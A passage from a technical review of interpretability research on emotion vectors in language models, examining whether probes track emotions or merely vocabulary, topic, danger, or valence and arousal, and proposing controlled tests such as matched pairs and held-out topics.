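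A general word list scores 0.69 on texts of this kind, and a language model scores 1.00. Neither Keeman nor Barenholtz reports a score for static vectors, which is the number we most need. If static vectors also scored close to 1, the near-perfect separation would be almost no evidence about whether models understand situations. If they scored 0.75, most of the models' success would need another explanation.

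The experiment would be easy to run, because Keeman's texts are public and Barenholtz has released code that runs the baseline on any labelled set of texts. Static vectors would probably do worse on the vignettes than on the Qwen stories, because a clinical psychologist who is trying to avoid obvious cues probably uses less stereotyped vocabulary than a 7B model does. Static vectors might also be much better at separating emotional from neutral text than at telling the eight emotions apart.

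Keeman's probes reach their ceiling in early layers (layer 3 of 32 in Llama-3-8B Instruct), but this doesn't settle the matter either. A few layers of attention may be enough to infer a death from an untouched plate and an urn, but they would certainly be enough to combine suggestive words.

### What static vectors leave open

The static vectors in Barenholtz show that a probe could pass these tests without using context. A probe on a language model may still use context to pass them, so the result doesn't establish that language models only add up words.

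Barenholtz also describes static vectors as a floor, since they are a crude way to capture word associations. A language model must beat them to support the claim that it tracks the situation, but it could also beat them by having learned richer associations between words, including different associations for "sharp" in different contexts.

Language models do better than averaged static word vectors on several tests. On the pain sentences, the direction built from static vectors separated pain from intense positive experiences with an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.71, whereas Tagliabue and colleagues report that the language-model direction separated the two in every model they tested. For work on emotion vectors, this suggests that averaged word vectors are poor at separating experiences that are easily confused because they are similarly arousing.

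The size of the lead is unknown for the twelve emotions because Sofroniew and colleagues did not release their stories and Barenholtz did not run a language model on the Qwen stories. Comparing the 0.84–0.88 here with Keeman's 0.93–0.99 for eight emotions would be misleading, since the texts, number of emotions and type of probe all differ.

We can't use the comparison with static vectors to answer causal questions, such as what happens when someone adds an emotion vector to a model's activations or whether the model uses that direction when it writes.

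A better way to separate words from situations is to keep the words fixed. Consider these two sentences:

- The doctor said it was not cancer, it was a harmless cyst.
- The doctor said it was not a harmless cyst, it was cancer.

The two sentences contain the same words, so their averaged static vectors are identical and score the same on any direction. If a fear probe consistently gives sentences like the second one a higher score, it must be using more than a sum of fixed word scores. None of the studies above tested emotion vectors on a set of such pairs.

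The Tylenol prompts differ only in dose, so it is unlikely that the vector responds only to emotion words, although the prompts can't separate fear from danger or unpleasantness. Barenholtz points out that averaged word vectors can't test this kind of result, and suggests that such results are the most likely source of evidence about the model itself.

Another option is to put the same passage after different contexts, such as a cheerful remark after either good news or a disaster. Static vectors for the remark would be the same in both cases, so any difference in a probe's score on it would have to come from the context. In *Emo-H2A*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) read valence and arousal from a language model to control a robot's face, and they likewise ask whether their readings follow the situation or only the words.

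A difference in valence readings between contexts would be hard to interpret with this method. The researchers built the valence axis from the output vectors of very pleasant and very unpleasant words, then applied it to the last layer, where the model predicts the next word. A lower reading after a passage about a disaster might only mean that unpleasant words had become more likely to come next.

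Keeman's vivid texts are weak evidence that models use more than vocabulary. Their mean score was 0.32 at layer 0, where Keeman describes the probe as essentially counting words, and some texts scored above 0.5. By layer 10 the mean had dropped to 0.04. The later layers seem to correct mistakes that come from the words alone, although this result comes from one model and 24 texts.

### Looking at the passages with the highest activation

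Researchers can also check what a vector represents more informally, by reading the passages from a large body of text where it is most active. If the top passages for "afraid" describe frightened people, the label looks right. Sofroniew and colleagues presented such passages for Claude.

Hollowell did the same for the 171 emotion vectors from Gemma-2-27B, using 47,274 documents, and then checked which token had the highest activation. For 90 of the 171 vectors, or 52.6%, it was a token with no conceptual content:

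| Token with the highest activation | Share of vectors |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 21.1% |
| Punctuation or symbol | 13.5% |
| Whitespace | 11.7% |
| Function word | 6.4% |

This is a minimum, because Hollowell did not judge whether the remaining tokens fit the emotion. Most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content, and a patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both.

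The vectors are probably not meaningless, because random directions peaked on tokens without conceptual content more often, 66.0% of the time compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors in the same analysis. Much of the problem seems to come from looking at extreme activations, whatever the direction.

Some of it also comes from the documents, because all the numerals were in a collection of chats that replaces people's names with placeholders such as "NAME_1". The activation peaked on the digit. Hollowell gives the example "NAME_1 was overjoyed". Gemma processes text from left to right, so the activation at the digit can't reflect the later word "overjoyed" and must depend on the earlier text or on the model's prediction of the text to come.

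Hollowell also checked whether each vector activates most strongly on its own emotion word. Only 148 of the 3,420 top documents (20 per vector) contained the vector's emotion word, and in 9 of those (6.1%) the highest activation was on that word.

The 6.1% is weaker evidence against word detection than it seems. The top documents average about 1,150 tokens, so a peak at a random position would land on a given word roughly 0.1% of the time. The emotion word is therefore much more likely to be the peak than an arbitrary word is. A model can also pass information about a word to later tokens, so a vector that depended entirely on "furious" might still peak on the full stop after it.

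The figure of 148 is more useful. If a vector mainly detected its own emotion word, such as "afraid", most of its top documents should contain that word, but for the average vector only about 4% do. This agrees with Keeman's result that probes work without emotion words. The vectors could still be detecting synonyms or accompanying vocabulary, because Hollowell searched only for the exact word.

The vectors for fear seem to depend heavily on the vocabulary that accompanies it. The top-20 lists for sixteen of them had 320 places but contained only 72 different peaks. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages. Hollowell describes the whole group as behaving like a single detector of racing hearts, the kind of conventional sign a writer uses when a prompt forbids the word "afraid". Hollowell also found that much of the arrangement of the emotion vectors is already present in Gemma's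 fixed token embeddings, which also suggests that they depend on vocabulary.

Even a convincing set of passages would be weak evidence for a label. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the sentences that most activated a single neuron suggested different meanings depending on the dataset. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), which reviews this work, people found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for individual coordinates of the model, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of sentences picked at random. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as a known weakness of interpreting directions from their top examples that the method can produce plausible explanations for arbitrary directions.

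The sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other, so readers will usually find something they have in common. The risk of misreading the direction is greater with emotion vectors, because readers already know the label and can interpret an ambiguous sign, such as a racing heart, to match it.

Hollowell argues that the vectors are still reliable for whole passages, and reports that each was at least one standard deviation more active on its own stories than on ordinary text. The size of that difference is reassuring, but the vectors came from those same stories, so we can't tell from this whether they respond to emotion or to vocabulary. A fairer test would be to mix the passages that most activate the emotion vectors with those that most activate random directions, hide the labels, and ask people which emotion, if any, each set expresses. It would also help to include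 passages with moderate activation, since those are far more common when someone uses the vector as a probe.

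## Does the probe read the topic?

A probe that doesn't depend on emotion words could still depend on what a text is about. If most of the grief texts describe a death, a probe that detects bereavement will pick them out, whether or not they contain the word "grief".

Probes can easily read topic from a model's activations. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) trained linear probes on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in several steps instead of writing from left to right. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the probes identified a text's topic with 95 to 96% accuracy. Most emotion research uses other kinds of models, so the result shows only that a strong topic signal can be available to a probe.

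### Three ways to control for topic

In a topic-crossed design, such as the stories used to derive Claude's emotion vectors, every topic appears equally often with every emotion, so a probe can't identify the emotion from the topic alone.

Crossing topics with emotions holds the premise constant, but the events still vary with the emotion, as the "desperate" story about the man who couldn't pay his rent showed. Sofroniew and colleagues published two more stories about a grandmother's ring in a pawn shop. In the "happy" story, a man on a good day buys the ring and takes the sunny route back to his office. In the "guilty" story, the man pawned the ring himself during a bachelor party, and his wedding is six weeks away. A probe could tell the three stories apart by detecting poverty, luck and betrayal rather than the emotions themselves.

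A stricter design trains the probe on some topics and tests it on others. Suppose a model has no general representation of fear, only a separate direction $f_t$ for fear in each of $k$ topics, such as hospital fear and office fear. Let these directions have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. A crossed collection then gives the vector

$$v = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} f_t.$$

A fearful text on any of the $k$ topics scores $1/k$ and a calm one scores 0, so without noise the AUROC is 1. On a new topic, both score 0 and the AUROC is 0.5. A crossed collection can therefore produce an apparent fear vector made of unrelated, topic-specific pieces, and we can detect this only by testing on a new topic.

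The test topics have to be quite different from the training topics. Claude's list of premises includes a neighbour who wants to install a fence and a neighbour who asks to cut down a tree on the property line. A random split could easily put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Holding out whole groups, such as every premise about neighbours, would be better. Barenholtz's static word vectors succeeded on unseen topics, so even then a probe can pass by using vocabulary that accompanies an emotion across topics.

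Matched pairs control for the most detail. The two texts in each pair have the same characters, setting and length, but only one is emotional. The average difference within pairs equals the ordinary difference of means, so pairing doesn't remove topic from the vector by itself. That benefit comes from the texts being similar. Pairs also allow a finer test of whether each emotional text scores higher than its partner.

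| Design | Excludes | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Topic-crossed | an emotion whose texts are mostly about one topic | separate directions for each topic, events, vocabulary |
| Held-out topics | anything specific to the training topics | events and vocabulary that accompany the emotion on every topic |
| Matched pairs | characters, setting, objects, length | the events that cause the emotion, and how serious they are |

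Pairing an emotional text with a neutral one tests only whether a probe detects emotion, so it could pass without distinguishing grief from rage. The designs work best together, for example when a probe is trained on pairs from some topics and tested on pairs from others.

Sofroniew and colleagues also checked whether their vectors carry the content of the stories. They steered Claude with 12 emotion vectors while it answered the question "What just happened?". In the published replies, Claude didn't invent events from the stories and mostly explained that it had no context. This is some evidence that the vectors don't contain particular scenes, but the model has a strong default answer to that question. When the prompt was "How does he feel?", the replies did include typical events. Steering with "nervous" produced a reply about a man waiting for a doctor to speak, and "surprised" produced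 one about a man who seemed to be in a hospital room. This is only weak evidence that the vectors carry events, because the unsteered reply also invented details and there is only one published reply per vector.

### Does grief over a death resemble grief over a career?

*Whether, Not Which* includes 12 keyword-free grief vignettes, four each about a death, a ruined career and the end of a relationship. If a model's activations mainly reflect emotion, the activations for these vignettes should resemble one another more than they resemble those for texts about rage or terror. If the activations mainly reflect topic, those for grief over a death should resemble those for other texts about death.

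Keeman compared the average cosine similarity between texts with the same emotion but different topics with the average between texts with different emotions. Keeman then used a permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times, to check whether the gap could be due to chance. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. Keeman ran this test for each of eight emotions in each of six models, for a total of 48 tests.

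Chance alone would put about 2.4 of the 48 tests below the usual threshold of 0.05. Keeman therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. For any test to be significant, the smallest p-value would have to be about 0.001 or less, or the second smallest about 0.002 or less, and so on. None of the tests was significant after the correction. The two smallest p-values were both for grief, at 0.004 in the base version of Gemma-2-9B and 0.006 in Llama-3-8B Instruct.

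The test was unlikely to detect an effect of the size that Keeman observed, so its null results don't show that the models encode topic instead of emotion. In Keeman's simulations, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.009. Most of the observed gaps were between 0.001 and 0.005, which gives a power of roughly 20 to 40%. Even if every emotion held together across topics in every model, most of the tests would have missed it. Keeman says that the null results aren't evidence of absence, and estimates that about three times as many vignettes would give the test enough power.

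The test also checks only whether emotion dominates. Evidence that topic dominates would be a gap in the other direction, with texts on the same topic resembling each other more than texts with the same emotion. Failing to find that emotion dominates neither establishes that topic dominates nor counts against it.

The grief results are suggestive at most. Both models read the same 12 grief texts, so a peculiarity of those texts could explain both results. The two smallest models had p-values of 0.55 and 0.68. All three grief topics are kinds of loss, so even a significant result could mean that the models represent loss rather than grief.

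The power estimate is uncertain. In Llama-3-8B Instruct, the average similarity was 0.956 among the grief texts and 0.802 between grief and other emotions. That gap of 0.154 is 17 times the smallest gap detectable in the simulations, yet the p-value was still as high as 0.006. Similarities probably vary much more in that model than in the others, in which case a single threshold can't be right for all six models.

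Keeman has released the data, so one simple check would be to count how many of the 48 uncorrected p-values are below 0.05. Assuming the stated power applies to single tests, we would expect about 10 to 19 if all the effects are real and 2.4 if none are. The count would be only a rough guide because the tests aren't independent.

A probe can also be accurate when the gaps in cosine similarity are small. Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared part of length 10, an emotion part of length 1 and a topic part of length 2. The three parts are at right angles to each other, and so are the parts for different emotions and for different topics. Two texts on different topics then have a cosine similarity of 0.962 if they share an emotion and 0.952 if they don't. The gap is only 0.01, and the topic part is twice as long as the emotion part, but a probe that reads the emotion part would never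 make a mistake.

A held-out-topic test would be more useful than overall similarity. Keeman's high AUROCs come from five-fold cross-validation, which splits the texts without holding out any topic. One could train the probes on two topics per emotion (64 texts) from the same vignettes and test them on the third (32). If the eight-way AUROC stayed near its original 0.93 to 0.99, the probes could hardly be relying on individual topics.

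### Matched pairs in AIPsy-Affect

*AIPsy-Affect*, which Keeman released in April 2026, has 192 keyword-free vignettes, twice as many as the earlier study. It has four vignettes for each combination of eight emotions and six domains. The domains are financial betrayal, professional violation, medical or institutional failure, caregiving, inheritance, and public witness. Each vignette has a matched neutral text.

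The new set includes the original vignettes, but these domains don't obviously match the topics of the earlier grief texts, which were death, career and relationship, so it is unclear how fully the first study crossed topic with emotion. If each emotion had its own three topics, the eight-way probes could have used topic to tell the emotions apart.

Keeman argues that three domains are too few to tell a feature for financial betrayal from a feature for an emotion. But two would be enough in a fully crossed set, because the betrayal feature would respond to every emotion in one domain and none in the other. The advantage of six domains is that an emotion feature that works in all of them is more likely to be general.

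In one of the rage vignettes, a father discovers that his daughter's college fund is empty. His brother signed six withdrawals over nine months, each just below the reporting limit, and made the last one the same week he advised the father to save more. The father has thrown the papers on the floor and keeps picking up the phone and putting it down. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by 4%, the brother co-signed the account, and there were six automatic deposits. The father has sorted the papers on a table and is updating a spreadsheet. The texts are 82 and 81 words long.

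Keeman describes the neutral text as the same scene with the affect removed, and argues that whatever distinguishes the two must in principle be tracking affect. That claim is too strong for this pair. One text is about a theft and the other is about a savings account. They differ in whether money is missing, whether someone has done wrong, how much is at stake and how agitated the father's movements are. The domain isn't really constant either, because removing the betrayal from a story of financial betrayal leaves only finance. Because a growing fund is mildly good news, the pair compares bad news with slightly good news.

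A probe that separates this pair of texts could be detecting theft, although it can't be detecting fathers, brothers, daughters, phones or college funds.

Two more versions of the story would help separate the explanations. In one, the fund is empty because six withdrawals paid for the daughter's tuition, as everyone had agreed, so there is no betrayal. In the other, the brother has stolen the money, but the father has suspected it for months and feels only relief that the secret is out. A probe for rage should give both versions a low score, while a probe for theft should give the second a high one.

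The word-list sentiment scorer that Keeman ran on *AIPsy-Affect* rated the emotional texts as more negative than the neutral ones, but its scores don't follow the valence of the emotions. On its scale from −1 to 1, the median ran opposite to the intended valence in six of the eight emotions:

| Emotion | Intended valence | Median word sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Amazement | positive | −0.450 |
| Vigilance | neutral to positive | −0.226 |
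| Admiration | positive | −0.190 |
| Rage | negative | 0.044 |
| Grief | negative | 0.058 |
| Loathing | negative | 0.070 |

The three negative emotions score so close to zero that "opposite" is an overstatement, and vigilance is a doubtful case. Still, a strength of the set is that a probe that sorted emotions by how pleasant their words are would do badly on it, since it would rate amazement as less pleasant than grief.

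The scores also suggest that emotion is confounded with high stakes. Keeman created the positive vignettes by reversing the outcome of situations such as financial betrayal. A story about recovering from an illness still mentions the illness, so the positive vignettes may well contain a lot of grim vocabulary. If so, something serious is at stake in both the positive and the negative vignettes, and a probe that separates them from the neutral texts may be detecting high stakes.

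Another of Keeman's results fits this explanation. A text classifier trained on GoEmotions gave the vignettes an average probability of 0.44 of being emotional, compared with 0.24 for the neutral texts. However, it named the right emotion in only 5.2% of the vignettes and favoured disgust for most of the emotions. The low accuracy is partly unavoidable, since the classifier has seven classes for eight emotions. Keeman concludes that the classifier detects affect but not its category, though it might equally be detecting that something disturbing has happened.

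Another 48 vignettes express the same emotions at moderate intensity. Keeman wrote them by lowering the stakes, for instance by making a betrayal ambiguous or more distant in time. They could show whether a probe's score rises with intensity, but they can't separate the intensity of the emotion from the seriousness of the event. They also have no matched neutral texts. Even in the full-intensity pairs, Keeman warns, the positive vignettes may differ from their neutral partners in how interesting they are.

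### Changing only the dose

Sofroniew and colleagues used two Tylenol prompts and varied only the dose in each, so the versions of each prompt are matched far more closely than any pair of stories. In the first prompt the user has back pain, and in the second the user is cheerful because the pain is gone. The fear vectors were more active at dangerous doses in both.

This excludes topic in the ordinary sense. A probe for medicine, drugs or pain should score the same at every dose, because the prompt is always about all three. The premises behind the emotion stories also don't include an overdose, so the vectors can't simply be matching a familiar scene. However, the danger does change with the dose, so the probe could be tracking danger rather than fear.

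The number itself probably does not explain the difference in "terrified". In the second prompt, the early layers showed no clear difference at the digit that changes. The difference grew in later layers and peaked just before Claude's reply, which suggests that the model had combined the dose with the rest of the sentence. Replacing the drug with something harmless, such as 8,000 mg of sugar (about two teaspoons), would test this directly.

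The user's fear is also an unlikely explanation, at least in the second prompt, because the user is delighted. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that just before the reply, the vector reflects both an assessment of the situation and preparation for a concerned answer. This complicates the comparison, because an answer to someone who has taken an overdose will contain urgent warnings whether or not the model represents fear.

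Four prompts would help to separate fear from danger:

| Prompt | Frightened user? | Danger to the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful after 8,000 mg of Tylenol | no | yes |
| Terrified after one 500 mg tablet | yes | no |
| Cheerful after 8,000 mg of sugar | no | no |
| Terrified after 8,000 mg of Tylenol | yes | yes |

The second and fourth prompts should score highest if the vector tracks the user's fear, and the first and fourth if it tracks danger. If it responds to both, the four scores would show how much each contributes. The published experiments used only versions of the first row, with different doses.

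Another example from the same study supports the view that the "afraid" vector detects danger. When a user asked whether it was safe to mix cocaine and alcohol, the vector was active on the parts of Claude's answer that listed the risks, such as a toxic compound, heart attack and stroke. The passage doesn't describe anyone as frightened, so it is close to the dry leaflet on poisoning that a danger detector should respond to. But the researchers chose this example from the transcripts with the highest activation and scaled the activations separately for each transcript, so we can't tell whether the vector was as active there as it would be on text about a terrified person.

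A defender of the "fear" label could reply that representing fear includes recognising what people would be afraid of. This is reasonable, and the two readings make the same predictions in most situations. Their predictions differ when someone is frightened of something harmless or calm in real danger, so those are the cases to test.

Sofroniew and colleagues ran two other tests that hold the topic constant. In one, a user says their marriage has been going either really well or really badly, then describes the same anniversary party in the same words. In the later layers, the "happy" vector was more active on the description when the marriage was going well. Neither the topic nor the wording of the description can explain this difference, so the vector's activation must depend on the earlier context. The vector could still be tracking whether things are going well in general, rather than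 happiness.

In the other test, two people have different emotions, and the text then mentions each of them again. In later layers, the vector for each person's emotion became more active when the text mentioned that person, while the other vector stayed low. A topic detector couldn't switch like this within a single text. But the prompts name the emotions, so the model may only be retrieving the emotion word paired with each person.

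### A classifier for unexpressed emotion

The most instructive failure in the same study is the classifier for 15 emotions, which did well on held-out dialogues but whose strongest activations on natural documents had little to do with emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues wanted it to track a speaker's emotion throughout a dialogue, even while the speaker talked about something else. Each dialogue had an introduction that described how the speaker felt, and the classifier read activations from that speaker's turns. Its accuracy on a held-out 10% of the data varied with the scenario:

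| What the speaker does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story with a different emotion | 76% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 83% |

Every result in the table is far above chance, but the classifier was less accurate when speakers expressed their emotion than when they hid it or discussed someone else's. If it were detecting the speaker's emotion from their words, open expression should be the easiest case.

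The introductions are one possible explanation, because they name the emotion and usually describe its cause. In the published example of hidden desperation, the speaker has lost a promotion that was supposed to help pay mounting medical bills. Attention can carry this information forward to the speaker's turns, so the classifier may have learned to retrieve it from the introduction. Natural documents rarely begin by summarizing how someone feels, so this would also explain why the classifier's activation on them was very low overall.

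The result for neutral topics is informative because the researchers took existing neutral conversations and generated only the introductions, so the conversations themselves couldn't vary with the emotion. In the other four conditions, the model also wrote the dialogue or story, so the emotion could have influenced the events or the wording. The drop to 39% is what we would expect if much of the accuracy in those conditions came from that influence, although the conditions differ in other ways too.

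Holding out 10% of the data could not reveal any of this, because the training and test sets had the same writer and the same kinds of introduction. Training on four of the conditions and testing on the fifth would have been stricter. Testing on text from a different source, as the researchers later did, is stricter still.

### Is disgust one thing?

A model may represent disgust through a family of features that each respond to disgust about a particular kind of thing, rather than through a single representation. Topic would then be part of how the model represents the emotion, although so far we have treated it as something to separate from emotion.

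*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) gives some evidence for this, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from thousands. The hope is that each feature has one meaning. The researchers gave seven Gemma and Llama models 9,870 texts whose writers had reported their own emotions, and asked which of six emotions each text implied. They then looked for features that, when switched off, lowered the score of the right answer.

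Disgust depended on an average of 72 features and fear on 34, and each disgust feature had about a quarter of the effect of a fear feature. To find out whether the many weak features were copies of one signal, Shu and colleagues grouped the texts by which features they activated and read the strongest examples in each group. In some models, disgust split into a bodily kind, about contamination, and a social kind, about people who violate norms. Joy sometimes split into shared experiences and achievements. Sadness was harder to divide because most of its groups centred on loss.

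This is suggestive, but the method could find such groups even if the models had a general representation of disgust. The clustering algorithm, k-means, always divides the texts into as many groups as the researcher requests, and people who read the groups can often name them. The number of features also depends on the autoencoder, and the researchers note that a wider one might capture finer distinctions.

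Social disgust might also be partly anger. The features for disgust and anger tended to be active on the same texts, with a correlation of 0.48. Copying disgust features into texts about other emotions often changed the model's answer to anger instead of disgust. The researchers point out that people who report disgust may also be angry, so some of the overlap could be in the emotions themselves.

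They also learned a multiplier for each emotion feature, which raised the models' average F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) from 0.60 to 0.70. The improvement was about as large, at 0.11, when they removed texts containing words or two-word phrases strongly tied to one emotion. It was only 0.05 and 0.06 on two other collections of text. The smaller gains may mean that the multipliers partly suit the situations in the original texts, though differences in labelling or style could also explain them.

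Transfer between topics would be a better test of the family hypothesis than clustering. One could train a disgust probe only on texts about rotten food and vomit, then test it on texts about corruption and cruelty, with angry texts for comparison. If the model has a general representation of disgust, the probe should still work. If the model has two unrelated features, the probe should be close to chance, even though a probe trained on both kinds of text would appear to detect disgust well.

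There could also be a middle case, with a shared core and additional features for each topic. With a crossed set such as *AIPsy-Affect*, we can estimate how much of the activation for each combination of emotion and domain comes from the emotion in general, how much from the domain in general, and how much only from the combination. A large contribution from the combinations would support the family hypothesis. Keeman lists a comparison of emotion and domain among the analyses the set should support.

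That set would be less useful for disgust, because its closest emotion is loathing and all six of its domains concern people and institutions. A loathing probe could transfer perfectly from financial betrayal to inheritance disputes and still fail to detect disgust at rotten meat.

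## Is it a particular emotion, or only valence and arousal?

A "fear" probe that works on every topic, even in text without emotion words, may still detect only that something is unpleasant and agitating. To rule this out, we need to know how much of the difference between emotion vectors comes from valence and arousal, and whether the rest is related to fear.

### How a component gets its name

Researchers usually name the principal components of a set of emotion vectors by correlating each emotion's position along them with human ratings. The components don't depend on the ratings, so the procedure doesn't force a high correlation.

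In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first principal component of the 171 emotion vectors explains 26% of their variance and had a correlation of 0.81 with valence across 45 emotions. The second explains 15%, had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal, and separates serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones.

Squaring these correlations shows that valence accounts for about 66% of the variation along PC1, and arousal for about 44% of the variation along PC2. The two components together cover only 41% of the variance among the vectors, so most of the differences between emotions lie in other directions. With 1,200 stories per emotion, little of the remaining variance can be random noise, but it could reflect the events and vocabulary that accompany each emotion.

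"Valence" may not be the best name for PC1, which may partly run from threat to safety. Its negative end is fear and panic in Claude, and "terrified", "hysterical" and "frightened" in Gemma. On Russell's circle, misery is almost pure displeasure, while fear is closer to pure arousal, so we would expect misery at the end of a valence axis. This evidence is weak, since other ratings place fear further toward the unpleasant end than Russell's circle does.

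Sofroniew and colleagues treat these correlations as a sanity check, and write that a simple embeddings model might show similar structure when applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone. That seems right. The correlations show that the vectors are sensibly arranged, but vectors that contained only valence and arousal would pass the same check even more easily.

### Valence and arousal in Gemma

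Hollowell's replication on the base version of Gemma-2-27B gave very similar numbers. PC1 accounted for 26.7% of the variance and PC2 for 13.4%. PC1 correlated with valence at 0.72 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.85) and PC2 with arousal at 0.67 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.80). Both of Claude's correlations fall inside these intervals. The components aren't blends of the two ratings, since PC1 correlated with arousal at only −0.13 and PC2 with valence at −0.02.

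Hollowell nevertheless doesn't count arousal as replicated, because of an additional requirement that each axis stay stable across layers and across lists of emotions of different sizes. Valence met this requirement and arousal didn't:

| Part of the model | PC1 and valence | PC2 and arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 0.479 | 0.179 |
| Layers 0–11 | 0.465 | 0.229 |
| Layers 12–21 | 0.476 | 0.245 |
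| Layers 22–26 | 0.685 | 0.272 |
| Layers 27–34 | 0.735 | 0.646 |
| Layers 35–40 | 0.735 | 0.729 |
| Layers 41–45 | 0.648 | 0.646 |

The arousal figures for layers 0 to 26 are absolute values of the correlation, whose sign changes from layer to layer. For example, the correlation is 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26.

The arousal result also depends on using the full list of emotions. When Hollowell recomputed the components from random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation between PC2 and arousal fell to 0.43, and in two thirds of the subsets arousal no longer lined up with PC2.

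A likely reason is that PC2 and PC3 account for similar shares of the variance, 13.4% and 11.6%. If two components had exactly equal variance, any rotation of the pair would describe the data equally well. When their variances are nearly equal, adding or dropping a few emotions can rotate them. At layer 26, the absolute correlation with arousal is 0.41 for PC2 alone and 0.71 for the best combination of PC2 and PC3.

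So Hollowell's conclusion is about whether PC2 is a stable arousal axis. The vectors can carry a lot of information about arousal even when PC2 is not a stable axis for it, as in Claude.

### What the token embeddings already contain

The first row of the table tests Anthropic's remark about simple embeddings. Hollowell computed the emotion vectors in that row from the same 205,200 stories without running any of the model's layers.

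Much of the structure was already there. "Afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.960, compared with 0.987 at layer 31. Clustering the emotions into ten families gave groups about as similar to the layer-31 families as the two least similar runs of the layer-31 clustering were to each other. The correlation with valence was already two thirds as strong as at layer 31.

Arousal reached only 0.18, and Hollowell concludes that the network has to construct it. That conclusion is probably too strong, because the figure covers only PC2. Hollowell cites earlier work in which researchers recovered human ratings from static word vectors, although arousal wasn't among the leading components. It seems safer to say that Gemma's later layers make arousal more prominent.

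### Axes fitted to ratings

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* instead fits its axes to each model's own ratings of the 27 emotions in GoEmotions. The researchers used ridge regression to predict the ratings $y$ from the emotions' positions $Z$ on the first $k$ principal components:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta \; \lVert Z\beta - y \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2.$$

The first term measures the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. The weights $\hat\beta$ define the axis as a mixture of components.

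In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best single component correlated with the model's valence ratings at 0.89 and with its arousal ratings at 0.54. The fitted axes reached 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. Hollowell attributes the weak single-component result for arousal to the short list of 27 emotions. This explanation is consistent with the subset results above.

How impressive is a fitted correlation of 0.87? It depends on how many components the regression could use. After centring, 27 vectors span at most 26 dimensions. An ordinary regression on $k$ of them explains an average of $k/26$ of the variance even if the ratings are random numbers:

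| Components used | Variance explained with random ratings | Corresponding correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 38% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 77% | 0.88 |
| 26 | 100% | 1.00 |

The researchers don't report the number of components, the size of the penalty or any cross-validation. With three components, 0.87 would be good evidence of an arousal axis, but with twenty and a weak penalty, we would expect 0.87 from random ratings. Fitting the axis on 26 emotions, predicting the remaining one, and repeating this for each emotion would settle the question.

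Llama's arousal ratings are also very uneven, with only sadness (−0.60) and disappointment (−0.47) below zero. An axis that scored these two emotions low and the other 25 equally high would correlate with the ratings at 0.79. The fitted axis might therefore mostly separate these two emotions from the rest.

The researchers also fitted the axes to human ratings, which raised the arousal correlation in Llama to 0.95. This doesn't address the problem, because the axes are still fitted to the same 27 vectors. They acknowledge that the circular arrangement of the emotions on the two axes is partly to be expected, because the ratings themselves follow a circle.

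In a better test, the researchers compared the axes with human ratings of 44,728 English words. They ran each word through Llama and measured its activation along the two axes. The correlation with human ratings was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. Apart from the steering experiments, this is the main evidence that the axes work on material they weren't fitted to. The evidence is good for the valence axis but weaker for the arousal axis, which explains only about 5% of the variation in human arousal ratings.

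The researchers suggest that arousal depends on context, which single words lack. This may be part of the reason, but when they asked the models to rate the words, the answers correlated with human arousal ratings at 0.44 to 0.55. The models evidently have more information about the arousal of isolated words than this axis captures.

Unpleasantness alone might also produce a correlation close to 0.23. In the 2018 version of the same lexicon, valence and arousal correlate at −0.27. If a direction tracked only unpleasantness, and tracked it as well as the valence axis does, it would correlate with arousal at about 0.71 × 0.27 = 0.19.

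### A V-shaped map of emotions

If arousal rises with the strength of valence, the second axis in a map of emotions might represent how strongly pleasant or unpleasant they are. This could be true of the maps in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026). Choi and Weber asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in GoEmotions comments and kept the activations for comments that the model classified correctly. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell their activations apart and used its accuracy as the distance between them. They then drew a two-dimensional map that preserved these distances as well as possible.

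The map was V-shaped, with neutral comments at the point and the positive and negative emotions along the two arms. It matched human valence and arousal ratings better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

In Hollowell's vectors, by contrast, the strength of an emotion's valence correlates with PC2 at only 0.24, so it explains about 6% of the variance in PC2, compared with about 45% for arousal. The difference may arise because Choi and Weber's map includes neutral comments, while Hollowell's vectors come only from emotional stories.

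The curve in the map is modest. When Choi and Weber reduced the emotions to one dimension, a method that follows curved paths preserved their neighbourhoods noticeably better than one that uses straight distances. With two or more dimensions, the methods performed about equally well. Linear probes should therefore miss little, but a linear control for valence may not control for its strength.

Choi and Weber also report that the emotions spread over many more than two dimensions. They measure this with the participation ratio, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along dimension $i$. The ratio is 2 if two dimensions share the variance equally and the rest have none. It was about 17 for 20 emotions in Gemma, and 9 to 14 for 16 emotions in Mistral.

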